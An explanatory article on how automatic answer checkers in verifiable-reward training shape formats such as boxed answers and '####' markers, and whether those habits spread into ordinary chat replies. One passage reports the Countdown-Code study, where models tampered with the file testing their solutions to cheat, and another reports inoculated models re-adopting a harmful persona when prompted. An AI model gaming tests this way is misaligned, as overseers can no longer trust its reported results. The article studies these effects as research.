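# Answer formats made for automatic graders and their appearance in ordinary conversation

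## How automatic checkers read answers, and what counts as a leak

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting text. Developers then train them further, and since late 2024 they have relied heavily on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and code. A computer program marks each attempt, and the model learns from the marks. The program first has to find the answer in what may be several pages of working, so the model learns to put it somewhere easy to find, such as in a box, after the words "Final Answer", or behind a row of hash signs. These habits might also turn up in ordinary conversation, where no program marks the reply. To find out whether they do, we need to know how models learn, how the marking works, and what else could put a box in a chat reply.

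### The stages of training

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Developers usually call the result a base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training an open family of models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. In a before-and-after comparison, "base model" more broadly means whatever model the reinforcement learning under study started from, even one that has already had other training.

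Supervised fine-tuning comes next in most recipes. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a paper that takes a model through all of these stages, describes it as more next-token prediction on pairs of prompts and example responses, which teaches the model to follow instructions and format its replies well. The model copies layout along with content, so if the worked solutions end with a boxed answer, it will learn to box its answers too.

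In preference training, people, or another model standing in for them, pick the better of two replies to the same prompt. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to those choices and trains the chat model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation trains the chat model on the pairs directly, without a reward model. Both methods suit questions that have no answer key. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost, where the score depends on clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness.

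Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR, or verifiable-reward training) replaces the judge with a program. The model writes several responses to a problem, a checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes responses like the rewarded ones more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the name came with a training recipe called Tülu 3 and that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular. A checker can cheaply grade more responses than any human judge could. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run of 10,400 steps with 512 responses in each, or about 5.3 million responses. That run also included a format reward, which is given for the required layout whether or not the answer is right. It covered the tags around the model's reasoning and carried the same weight as the reward for correctness.

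Not every model passes through all four stages. The run just described, which produced a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning.

### One problem, from response to reward

The verl *Quickstart*, a tutorial for an open-source training library, uses a school problem in which Katy makes coffee with teaspoons of sugar and cups of water in the ratio 7:13. She uses 120 teaspoons and cups in total, and the task is to find how many teaspoons of sugar she used. Sugar makes up 7 of the 20 parts, so the answer is 7/20 of 120, which is 42.

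Suppose a model works this out correctly and closes with the line `Answer: $42$`. The dollar signs are LaTeX, the typesetting language in which mathematicians write formulas as typed commands. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* (2025), a checker from a working training library, would process the response like this:

1. **Extraction.** The code throws away all but the last 300 characters. It looks for the word "answer" followed by a colon, and takes whatever stands between the last such marker and the end of the line: `$42$`.
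2. **Normalisation.** It strips the dollar signs and any spaces, removes commas from numbers, unwraps a box if there is one, and deletes a fixed list of words that includes "dollars", "inches", "students" and, oddly, "childrentickets". This leaves `42`.
3. **Comparison.** It treats the answer key in the same way and tests whether the two strings are identical.
4. **Reward.** They are, so the response earns 1.0. Anything else earns 0.0.

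If the model does the same arithmetic but ends, as a person might, with "so the answer is 42", the extractor finds no marker because there is no colon. It returns the placeholder "[INVALID]", which does not equal 42, so the reward is 0, the same as for a wrong answer. The later steps can also reject correct answers. `Answer: 42 teaspoons` scores 0 because "teaspoons" is not on the list of words to delete, while `Answer: 42 dollars` scores 1. `Answer: 42.` scores 0 because of the full stop.

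The NVIDIA code has a stricter setting that reads only the last `\boxed{}` in the final 100 characters and compares its unaltered contents with the answer key. The checker in the verl tutorial looks for the number after "####" and gives a score of 0 if the answer is wrong or if it cannot find one. The documentation of siirl, another training library, describes a strict method that requires "####" and a flexible one that takes the last number in the text. The flexible method would find the 42 in "the answer is 42", but it would read "she used 42 of the 120" as 120. When researchers test models, they similarly distinguish strict scoring, which counts a right answer only in the required format, from lenient scoring, which counts it wherever the model states it.

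Real checkers often lose answers in this way. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes a popular public ranking of models that had accepted answers only in the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." When one model wrote "So it's \frac{1}{9}", the old checker extracted nothing. When the company rescored all 3,751 models with a more tolerant checker, their scores rose by an average of 4.66 percentage points. Scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because those models usually marked their answers with boxes, which the old checker could not read.

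Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured the problem more systematically by rewriting correct answers without changing the mathematics. The four checker configurations tested accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one widely used default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures on forms it was supposed to handle. Real models do not produce such variants at the rates Xin did, so these figures do not measure how often checkers fail in a training run. But Gupta and Joshi report an audit of 226,000 responses that checkers had rejected, in which 38.5% were correct, most often rejected because of their language, formatting or notation.

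A checker can be less literal than this. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the general case as V(H(Q, R), A), where Q is the question, R the response, A the reference answer and V the judgement, 1 or 0. H determines the judge's input. It may extract the contents of the last box, or it may pass on the question and the whole response. Rule-based checkers need the extractor. A language model acting as judge can read the entire response, so the marker is optional in principle, though Li and colleagues still told the model that wrote their test responses to box its final answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared rule-based and model-based checkers as sources of training reward and found that a strong model-based checker mattered more on data whose answers are harder to verify. For code, the checker usually runs the program against tests.

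### Four habits and where they came from

The boxed answer goes back to the MATH dataset, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues released in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). Each of its 12,500 competition problems has a worked solution with the final answer inside LaTeX's `\boxed{}` command. The command draws a frame around a result on a typeset page, and in MATH it also let a program tell where the answer began and ended, however much working came before it. The dataset also used formatting rules (simplified fractions for probabilities, no multiplication signs before variables, polynomials in decreasing order) so that each answer would have close to one correct form.

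Verbal markers have several sources. The row of hash signs comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025) points out that GSM8K's reference solutions always give the final number after "####". According to Hugging Face, the sentence that caused problems for so many models on the leaderboard came from the work on Minerva, a mathematical language model presented in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022). NVIDIA's function for reading "Answer:" still has Minerva in its name.

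MATH is also a source of LaTeX-heavy notation, since all its problems and solutions are written in LaTeX. Hendrycks and colleagues chose LaTeX because it can express mathematics flexibly without unusual symbols. They also released a much larger collection for pretraining, with over 100,000 exercises from Khan Academy and about 5 million generated by scripts.

The source of rigid numbered steps is harder to trace. Both datasets come with step-by-step solutions, but the published examples are in ordinary prose, and GSM8K's problem writers could explain things in their own style. Training prompts are one possible source. The code of Oumi, a library for training models, adds "Let's think step by step" to every GSM8K question, though this phrase doesn't specify that the steps should be numbered.

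Checkers do not need all four. A rule-based checker often cannot work without its box or marker. LaTeX can matter inside the answer, where a checker may require a fraction in a particular form, but LaTeX in the surrounding explanation does not affect the score. Steps usually do not affect it either. The Minerva evaluation counted a solution as correct if the final answer matched, whatever the quality of the reasoning, and the NVIDIA code discards most of a long solution before looking for the answer. But a checker module on GitCode, a code-hosting site, lists a `reasoning_steps_reward` function beside its accuracy and format rewards, so some developers do reward steps directly. More often the format reward covers tags and markers. An OpenDILab training tutorial gives 10% of the reward for reasoning tags followed by a box and 90% for the right answer.

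Some formatting habits are stronger evidence of a leak than others. People had good reasons to write numbered steps for recipes and LaTeX for physics homework long before models were trained with automatic graders. They had no such reason to put `\boxed{}` around dating advice, so its appearance there is much stronger evidence that the habit came from that training.

### What counts as a leak

A leak is a grader-facing format that appears without a request, in a place where no checker reads, and more often after verifiable-reward training than before it. Someone asks how long to boil an egg, say, and the reply ends with `\boxed{7 minutes}`. The last condition makes this a claim about many replies, because a single boxed egg could come from a model that always did that. The natural measure is therefore a difference:

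leakage rate = share of ordinary chat replies with the format after training − share before training

In an invented example, if 12 replies in 1,000 contained a box before training and 30 in 1,000 did afterwards, the leakage rate for boxes would be 1.8 percentage points. The models from before and after training have to answer the same prompts under the same instructions, or the difference means little. It also makes sense to count each format separately, since a rise in numbered lists could easily hide a rise in boxes.

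Instructions are the most obvious source of false alarms, because a format the model was told to use is not a leak. A student may ask for the final answer in a box, or the instruction may be somewhere the person reading the reply can't see. DeepSeek-R1-Zero received every training question inside a template that told it to put its reasoning in one pair of tags and its answer in another, and Oumi's prompt asks for the answer after "####". A company running a homework app can do much the same with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first message. If that prompt asks for boxed answers, a pupil who asks the app which film to watch may get a boxed title because the model followed its instructions, perhaps too literally.

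The habit of boxing answers may also predate reinforcement learning. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions outside the subjects they had trained on. Among outputs from which a fixed extractor could read an answer, 26.6% contained a box before this training and 58.3% did afterwards, so the training can't account for all the boxes. The 31.7-point increase is not a leakage rate, because these were test questions rather than conversations. Models can pick up such habits in earlier stages of training. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and reasoning traces in the second phase of Olmo 3's base training, and supervised fine-tuning examples can teach a layout directly. A comparison between the raw text predictor and the finished chatbot therefore attributes to reinforcement learning whatever the model learned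 by imitation in between.

A count of leaks also has to use the raw text of replies, because chat windows can display the same characters differently. If a user asks for the area of a circle and the model writes `\pi r^2`, a window that renders LaTeX shows a formula, while one that does not shows a backslash and some letters. Similarly, a boxed answer appears as a frame in one window and as a LaTeX command in the other. Complaints about odd symbols in chat replies will therefore mix faults in the software with habits in the model.

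## Why training on checked answers could change other replies

No checker marks a reply about boiling eggs, so no reward depends on whether the model puts "7 minutes" in a box. If verifiable-reward training causes boxes to appear in such replies, it must have made them more likely on maths problems, and this change must have carried over to prompts not used in training. Simple arithmetic shows how training can make boxes more likely on maths problems. It is much harder to say whether the change then spreads to other prompts, and there are decent theoretical arguments on both sides.

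### How a reward for right answers can favour the box

Many verifiable-reward runs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), or a variant of it. GRPO compares the reward for each response with the rewards for the whole group of responses to the same problem (64 in that paper's own run):

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes a response more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely, though a built-in limit keeps any single update from being too large. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the method reinforces an opening pleasantry as much as the arithmetic that earned the reward.

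Suppose a model answers the coffee problem eight times. It puts the answer in a box four times and states it in a plain sentence the other four. In each format, three answers are right and one is wrong.

| Responses | Advantage if the extractor reads only boxes | Advantage if it reads both forms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 boxed, right | +1.29 | +0.58 |
| 1 boxed, wrong | −0.77 | −1.73 |
| 3 unboxed, right | −0.77 | +0.58 |
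| 1 unboxed, wrong | −0.77 | −1.73 |

With the box-only extractor, three responses earn 1 and five earn 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, which gives the advantages in the middle column. Training discourages correct unboxed answers as strongly as wrong ones. On average, a boxed response gets +0.77 and an unboxed one gets −0.77, although both kinds were equally likely to be correct.

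If the extractor reads both boxed and unboxed answers, six responses earn 1 and the mean is 0.75. The average advantage is now (3 × 0.58 − 1.73) / 4, or zero, for boxed and unboxed responses alike. Training still favours right answers, but it neither encourages nor discourages boxing them.

In real groups, boxed and unboxed responses won't always be right equally often. If all four boxed responses happened to be right and only two of the unboxed ones were, boxing would get an average advantage of +0.58 even with the tolerant extractor. Chance differences like this should cancel out over thousands of problems, but a real correlation between boxing and correctness would not. For example, a model that boxes its answer only when it has finished the working will be right more often when it boxes, so training will favour the box with either extractor.

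The pressure to box answers also depends on how many responses already use a box. With the box-only extractor, if only one of eight responses has a boxed right answer, it gets an advantage of +2.65. If no response has a box, all eight score 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the prompt or earlier training has to produce at least a few boxes before reinforcement learning can encourage more. Once all eight have a box, their average advantage is zero, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero.

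Variants of GRPO change these numbers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), for instance, identified a bias in the method that may make incorrect responses progressively longer, and proposed a corrected version. Without the division by the standard deviation, +1.29 and −0.77 would become +0.625 and −0.375, but right answers without a box would still get the negative value.

### Why a maths habit might reach other prompts

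A language model uses the same weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, for maths problems and ordinary conversation. An update that makes `\boxed{` more likely after a maths problem can easily change the model's replies in conversation too. The reward does nothing to prevent this, because a model that has learned to box only the answers to maths problems writes the same text on those problems as one that has learned to box every answer. Both earn the same reward, so the training data do not determine which rule the model learns.

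Fine-tuning a model on maths answers can change the style of its replies to unrelated prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions from GSM8K, with the answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then also used Spanish and capital letters when replying to prompts from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations. When half of the maths answers were in Spanish and half in French, the model answered the chat prompts in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%.

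Tan and colleagues' result resembles the spread of answer formats into conversation, since a form of writing learned on maths problems appeared in other replies. But they used supervised fine-tuning on text that the model would hardly ever have written by itself. A language also affects every word of a reply, while a box appears once, usually at the end of a calculation. Their result makes it hard to maintain that writing habits learned on maths problems appear only in maths answers, but it gives little idea of how often a box would appear in ordinary conversation.

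### When the training prompt asks for the format

Tan and colleagues also found a way to stop the spread. They put the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example without changing the answers. When they removed the sentence and tested the model on chat prompts, it almost never used Spanish, though it still often wrote in capitals. When they trained with a sentence about capitals instead, the model still often used Spanish but almost never wrote in capitals. They call the technique inoculation prompting, and they think it works because the instruction makes the habit unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the idea in probabilities. The more an instruction raises the likelihood of a response before training, the less training signal remains for the model to learn that response as a general habit.

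Prompts for verifiable-reward training often tell the model which answer format to use, as Oumi's does when it asks for "####", and developers may be keeping the habit out of chat by accident. GRPO gives another reason to expect this. If the instruction leads the model to box its answer in all eight responses in a group, boxing has no average advantage and the reward stops favouring it. The risk is higher when the prompt never mentions boxes but the extractor reads only boxed answers.

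Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, offer a simple way to put numbers on this. They define

k = change in the behaviour under a neutral prompt / change under the training prompt

If k is 1, the whole effect of training carries over, and if k is 0, none of it does. When the neutral prompt is an ordinary chat message and the behaviour is boxing, the top of the fraction is the leakage rate. In an invented example, k is 0.5. If the training prompt asks for a box, the model might box 90% of its answers before training and 100% after, and the leakage rate would be 5 percentage points. If the training prompt doesn't mention boxes, the model might go from 20% to 100%, and the leakage rate would be 40 points.

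When Wichers and colleagues estimated k for eight traits, such as playfulness and brevity, it was consistently close to 1. This result may not carry over to chat, because the prompts in that test differed only in a closing phrase that asked for a certain kind of response, and the tasks were all of the same kind. A competition problem and a request for dating advice differ far more, so k could be much lower between them.

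Both inoculation papers studied supervised fine-tuning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) provides a clearer example from reinforcement learning, using an arithmetic puzzle in which the model can cheat by tampering with the file that tests its solution. During training, the prompt contained a sentence that encouraged the cheat, and two Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time. When the sentence was removed, the cheating almost disappeared. The paper describes the behaviour as "prompt-conditioned rather than deeply internalized". However, Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, summarise later work in which inoculation only partly prevented cheating learned through reinforcement learning. They also note that Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude models.

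It is less clear whether the instruction has to name the habit. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) studied seven inoculation set-ups and reports that a fixed but arbitrary training prompt can also keep a habit from appearing when that prompt is absent. If so, any standard template around the maths problems might keep the box out of other replies, even if the template never mentions it. But Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant instructions such as "Answer in English" worked much worse than relevant ones, and Tan and colleagues had similar results. Probably a fixed template gives some protection, and a template that asks for the format gives more.

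A habit that depends on the prompt can still come back. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), one set of inoculated models never identified themselves as Hitler without a system prompt, but did so 90% of the time when given the instruction used in training. Slight paraphrases with the same meaning also brought the behaviour back, but the instruction with a single descriptive term removed did not. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues trace such failures to using one prompt for all training examples, which leaves it unclear when the behaviour should appear. Prompts that do not ask for the behaviour can then trigger it.

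The wording of two prompts may not show how similar they are to a model. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the internal activity of Qwen2.5 models just before they responded. Prompts that revived a suppressed behaviour more strongly produced activity closer to that of the training context, and this closeness predicted the revival better than similarity of text did. The evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours, but it suggests that a question about splitting a restaurant bill could lead to a boxed answer even if it shares few words with a competition problem.

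### Staying close to the starting model

A different argument against leakage is that reinforcement learning may not change the model very much. *DeepSeekMath* includes an explicit restraint, the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and the penalty grows as the model in training moves away from a reference copy of itself. For each token it equals

r − ln r − 1, where r = probability under the copy / probability now

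If the copy gives `\boxed{` a 20% chance at some point and the model now gives it 80%, r is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.64. *DeepSeekMath* weights the penalty by 0.04. Differentiating the formula shows that the penalty pushes that token down with a strength of 0.04 × (1 − 0.25), or 0.03, while a correct boxed answer in the example above pushes it up with a strength of 1.29. So the penalty does little to discourage the box as long as boxing brings extra reward.

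The penalty for moving away from the original model may matter more once every response has a box and the reward no longer pushes the model to add one. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Format Reward Function in GRPO Training Doesn't Stabilise*, a user reports that a format reward rose quickly and then stuck at around 0.96. The user's theory is that the penalty pulls the model back towards its old format until some responses fail, and the reward then pushes it towards the new format again. The thread's opening post does not test this theory.

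For chat, the bigger limitation is that GRPO computes the penalty only on responses to the training questions, so a question about eggs never enters the calculation. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that such a penalty can protect older behaviour only if the new training data are close enough to the old. A penalty computed on competition problems might therefore help preserve how a model answers homework questions but have very little effect on how it gives dating advice.

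Reinforcement learning may keep a model close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on maths, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with a reward only for success and no KL penalty. As the GRPO models improved on the new task, their scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed, while supervised fine-tuning produced similar gains but weakened older abilities. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task alone, predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models.

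Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own current responses. The model was already fairly likely to write these responses, so training adjusts how likely each one is and doesn't pull the model towards text from another source. To test this explanation, they compared four methods. The two that used the model's own responses stayed close to the starting model, while the two that used outside responses moved further from it. This held whether or not the method penalised wrong answers.

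They also proved, for a simplified setting with right-or-wrong rewards, that this kind of training ends at the model closest to the starting one that always earns the reward. If the eight responses in the coffee example are the model's full range of behaviour, that closest model keeps the responses that earned 1 and drops the others. Its KL divergence from the starting model is minus the logarithm of the share it keeps. With the tolerant extractor, it keeps six of the eight responses, for a divergence of 0.29, and still boxes half of its answers. With the box-only extractor, it keeps three, for a divergence of 0.98, and boxes all of them. Requiring a box therefore more than triples the smallest change that earns full reward. If all eight responses had already been boxed, the requirement would not have increased the divergence.

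Some theoretical work gives more reason to expect old behaviour to survive training. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models old and new behaviour as separate clusters and finds that KL-regularised reinforcement learning disturbs the old cluster only where the two overlap, and that this disturbance shrinks exponentially as the clusters move apart. But its training target explicitly includes the old behaviour, and a box-only reward does not. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a toy linear model that fitting the style of the examples can cause forgetting even if every example is correct, and that a reward that ignores style avoids this. The tolerant extractor provides such a reward, but the box-only extractor loses that protection because it rewards style directly.

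On-policy training may also do less to reduce forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues claim. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studied distillation, in which one model learns to match another's outputs. In its main comparison, the learning rate (the size of each update) affected forgetting more than whose responses the model learned from. At equal learning rates, training on responses the model hadn't written itself usually caused slightly less forgetting.

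These studies define forgetting as a loss of ability, so they could miss a leaked format. A model could put a box around every short answer and still know as much history and write as good code as before. Shenfeld and colleagues included one test of following instructions but did not count unrequested formats. Small overall changes to a model make widespread leakage less likely but don't rule out a small, specific leak. Developers may also train the model on conversations afterwards, which could remove boxes that had spread to other replies.

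### Drift that the reward permits

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, an October paper, seem at first to reach the opposite conclusion. They study language drift, in which a model's writing moves away from normal human usage, mainly in the reasoning that comes before the answer. They prove three theorems:

- Verifiable-reward training permits unlimited drift. From any starting model, the expected reward can hold steady or rise while the writing moves as far from human language as you like.
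- Supervised fine-tuning puts a ceiling on drift, because the model has to approach a fixed body of example text, and that text lies a fixed distance from human language.
- A limit on drift is also a limit on reward. Whatever the limit, a looser one allows a higher maximum reward.

The proofs assume that reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, that texts have finite length, and that every possible text has a nonzero probability. They also define a training run very broadly, as any series of models in which expected reward never drops from one model to the next. To prove that drift can be unlimited, Sullivan and Koller mix the starting model with an imaginary one that always writes the least human-like reasoning available and then gives the best answer. As the imaginary model's share grows, the drift grows without limit and the reward never falls below its starting level.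 This satisfies the definition, but it gives no reason to think that training with GRPO would produce such drift.

"Permits unbounded drift" therefore means that the reward sets no limit on drift, not that it causes leakage. Sullivan and Koller say that verifiable-reward training does not in itself cause drift, and they cite Shenfeld and colleagues as a reason to expect little of it in many cases. In their theorem about limits on reward, the best-scoring model gives a single answer with complete certainty. Since people would sometimes give another answer, the model's measured drift is infinite, even if every sentence it writes is perfectly normal. Sullivan and Koller argue that this still counts as language drift, but it is very different from a model putting a box around its answer to a question about dinner plans.

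They tested when drift happens in practice by training small Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models on GSM8K with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning, using five random seeds for each. The prompt asked for the answer after "####". They then cut off the models' reasoning at various points and had three other models guess the final answer from the fragment alone. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. For Qwen, there was practically no difference.

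Sullivan and Koller attribute this to what the models could do before training. Even on a generous count, the Llama and Gemma base models had solved 8% and 3% of the problems, so they had to discover new ways of working. Qwen had already produced a right answer to about 61%, but it then invented another question and answered that too, and the extractor took the last answer in the text. By their estimate, about two-thirds of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop, a habit it learned because of the extractor but one that most readers would welcome.

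The box looks more like Qwen's case. A model that has seen plenty of LaTeX can already write `\boxed{}`, so training only has to make it do so more often. On Sullivan and Koller's account, that should cause little drift in the language of its reasoning. A leak is a different change, in which the model uses a familiar form where it doesn't belong, and experiments run only on GSM8K cannot detect it.

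### How to tell a general habit from a prompt-conditioned one

Suppose a developer finds that boxed answers have become more common in chat after verifiable-reward training. If the model has learned to box short answers in general, the increase should be about as large for questions about boiling times and film titles as for questions about restaurant bills. If the habit depends on how closely the prompt resembles the training problems, boxes should be common in physics homework, occasional in questions about tipping, and close to absent in dating advice.

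Changing the instructions is a second way to tell a prompt-conditioned habit from a general one. A prompt-conditioned habit should largely vanish from maths answers when the tester removes the training template, as the cheating did in *Countdown-Code*, and reappear when the tester puts an egg question inside that template. A general habit would change much less in either case. Asking for a different format is a harder test because the model then has to suppress the box. Several experiments have tried this on test questions.

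A training experiment could help identify the cause. Three copies of one model would train on the same problems. The first copy's prompts would ask for a boxed answer, while the prompts for the other two wouldn't mention boxes. The extractor would accept only boxed answers from the first two copies, but any clear statement of the answer from the third. If asking for a box teaches the model to use one only when asked, the second copy should box answers most often in ordinary conversation. If the third copy does so just as often, the box-only extractor is probably not the cause.

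In all of these tests, the developer would need to report chat replies by topic, because a leakage rate of 3 percentage points could mean 3 extra boxes per hundred replies on every subject, or 60 per hundred on the 5% of prompts that involve a calculation and none elsewhere.

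## Experiments that reward the format, and what changes inside the model

To find out what an answer format contributes to training, several groups have rewarded models for putting their answers to maths problems in a box, whether or not the answers were right. The models learned the format within a few dozen steps, and many also got more answers right. Other researchers have looked inside models to see what the training changed, or checked which words it changed in a resignation email.

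### Rewarding the box and ignoring the answer

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with 7 billion weights, using GRPO with several rewards. The standard reward gave 1 for a right answer. Another gave 1 to any response with something inside `\boxed{}`, right or wrong. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from the MATH dataset. After 300 steps, training with the standard reward had raised the score by 29.1 points, and training with the box reward had raised it by 13.8.

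When Shao and colleagues rewarded responses at random, with a 50% chance for each, the score rose by 21.4 points, more than it did with the box reward. They trace this to the limit that GRPO places on each update, which under random rewards tends to favour what the model was already likely to write. So a rise in accuracy under a box reward doesn't show that the box was responsible, or that about half of what the model learned was presentation.

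In this model, the gain seems to have come from writing Python. Before training, 65% of its responses to MATH-500 contained Python code, although it had no way to run any. It got 60.9% of those right, against 28.0% of the rest. After 150 steps with the box reward, 93% of its responses contained code. When Shao and colleagues changed the reward so that a response needed a box and no Python, the gain disappeared. The original reward checked only for the box but changed how the model wrote the rest of its solution, so a habit that spreads to ordinary conversation may not be the one the reward checked for.

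The same reward improved general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, while Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse. One OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its responses but scored much higher without it, and the box reward lowered its score. When the reward also ruled out Python, the score rose by 8.9 points.

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, found larger benefits with a stricter format reward. Their checker used algebra software to test whether the answer was well-formed mathematics, but not whether it was correct. The table shows average scores on three sets of maths problems. The last column divides the gain from the format reward by the gain from a correctness reward.

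| Model | Before | Format reward | Correctness reward | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| Llama3.1-8B (OctoThinker) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

These shares are rough, because one of the three sets has only 30 problems, so one more right answer moves the average by 1.1 points. The shares for Qwen also look much higher than Shao and colleagues' result, but the two teams may have stopped training at different points. On MATH-500, Xin and colleagues' 7B model reached 72.6% with the format reward. Shao and colleagues' model scored 71.4% after 150 steps but only about 63% by step 300. The Llama model in the table had gone through an extra stage of training to prepare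 it for reinforcement learning, which may be why it gained when Shao and colleagues' Llama models did not.

Xin and colleagues then added a reward for length, which applies in full only when the format is right. If x is the length of the response as a fraction of the maximum, the reward is

1 − (1 − x/0.5)² when x is at most 0.5, and 1 − 2((x − 0.5)/0.5)² when x is larger

A well-formatted response of half the maximum length earns 1 for format and 1 for length. One that runs to the limit earns 1 for format and −1 for length, for a total of 0. The 7B model averaged 56.8 with this reward, higher than with the correctness reward, even though the reward didn't depend on whether the answer was right. Its responses also used words such as "wait", "verify" and "step-by-step" more often, especially on hard problems. A checker that doesn't grade the working could therefore still encourage laborious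 steps, although more talk of steps doesn't necessarily mean more numbered lists.

A format reward can also make a model much less accurate. In a small experiment with 100 GSM8K problems, a Qwen model with half a billion weights was rewarded for putting an answer between two tags. Over 100 steps, the share of responses that did this rose from 43.8% to 100%, while accuracy, judged by the last number in the response, fell from 22.8% to 2.5%. Most of the fall came in the first 20 steps. A reward that combined format and accuracy improved both, and one that accepted the right number anywhere made the tags rarer. The experiment used a single random seed, so the exact figures may not mean much, but Xin and colleagues also warn that their method should give limited gains when the starting model is weak.

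### Finishing an answer and marking it

Rewarding only the format can still lead models to produce more right answers, partly because they could already solve many of the problems, but unreliably. Xin and colleagues gave the untrained 7B model 64 attempts at each MATH-500 problem, and it solved 94.0% of them at least once. After training with the format reward, the figure was still 94.0%.

Some models fail because they don't finish their responses. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail, repeated to fill every batch. By step 60, the share of its MATH-500 responses that contained a boxed answer had risen from 59.6% to 97.4%, and its accuracy from 36.0% to 69.8%. To see whether the model was just boxing answers it would have given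 anyway, Wang and colleagues had another model look for the correct answer anywhere in each response. It found the correct answer in 35.8% of responses before training and 70.6% at step 60, so the trained model was producing about twice as many correct answers, boxed or not.

Wang and colleagues point out that about 40% of the untrained model's responses ended in repetition. Such responses may never reach an answer, so rewarding the box also encourages the model to stop and give one, much as Sullivan and Koller's Qwen model learned to stop inventing new questions. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the format, using 1,209 problems, MATH-500 accuracy rose from 36.0% to 65.0%, compared with 73.6% when they rewarded correct answers. In the run with one problem, accuracy kept rising slowly after step 60, to 74.0%, while the share of responses with a box stopped growing, so the later improvement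 can't have come from more boxes.

Other models finish but leave out the marker. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tested the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems before any further training. It scored 0.275 with lenient scoring and 0.050 with strict scoring, because only 9.2% of its responses had a valid marker. In one problem about DVDs, the original model correctly worked out the answer, 7, and stopped. After reinforcement learning, it did essentially the same arithmetic and put answer tags around the 7. A benchmark would count this as a newly solved problem, although both replies give a reader the same information.

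### Following features through training

Du and colleagues studied what changes inside a model as it learns to do this. They trained the model with GRPO for 600 steps, giving it a reward of 1 only if the right answer appeared inside answer tags or a box. They saved a copy every 50 steps, which gave them 13 copies to compare, including the original.

At each layer, this model represents the text it has read as a list of 1,536 numbers, which rarely mean anything individually. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild such lists by adding together a few patterns from a large dictionary. Here the dictionary had 12,288 patterns, called features, and at most 32 could be active at a time. Researchers can work out roughly what a feature represents by looking at the words on which it is most active.

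Comparing copies is difficult because autoencoders trained separately number their features in different ways. Feature 500 in one dictionary may have nothing to do with feature 500 in the next. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by pooling the activity of all 13 copies, training one autoencoder on the pool, and freezing it. They could then run every copy through the same dictionary and calculate how much each feature had changed:

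drift = mean activity in the last copy − mean activity in the original

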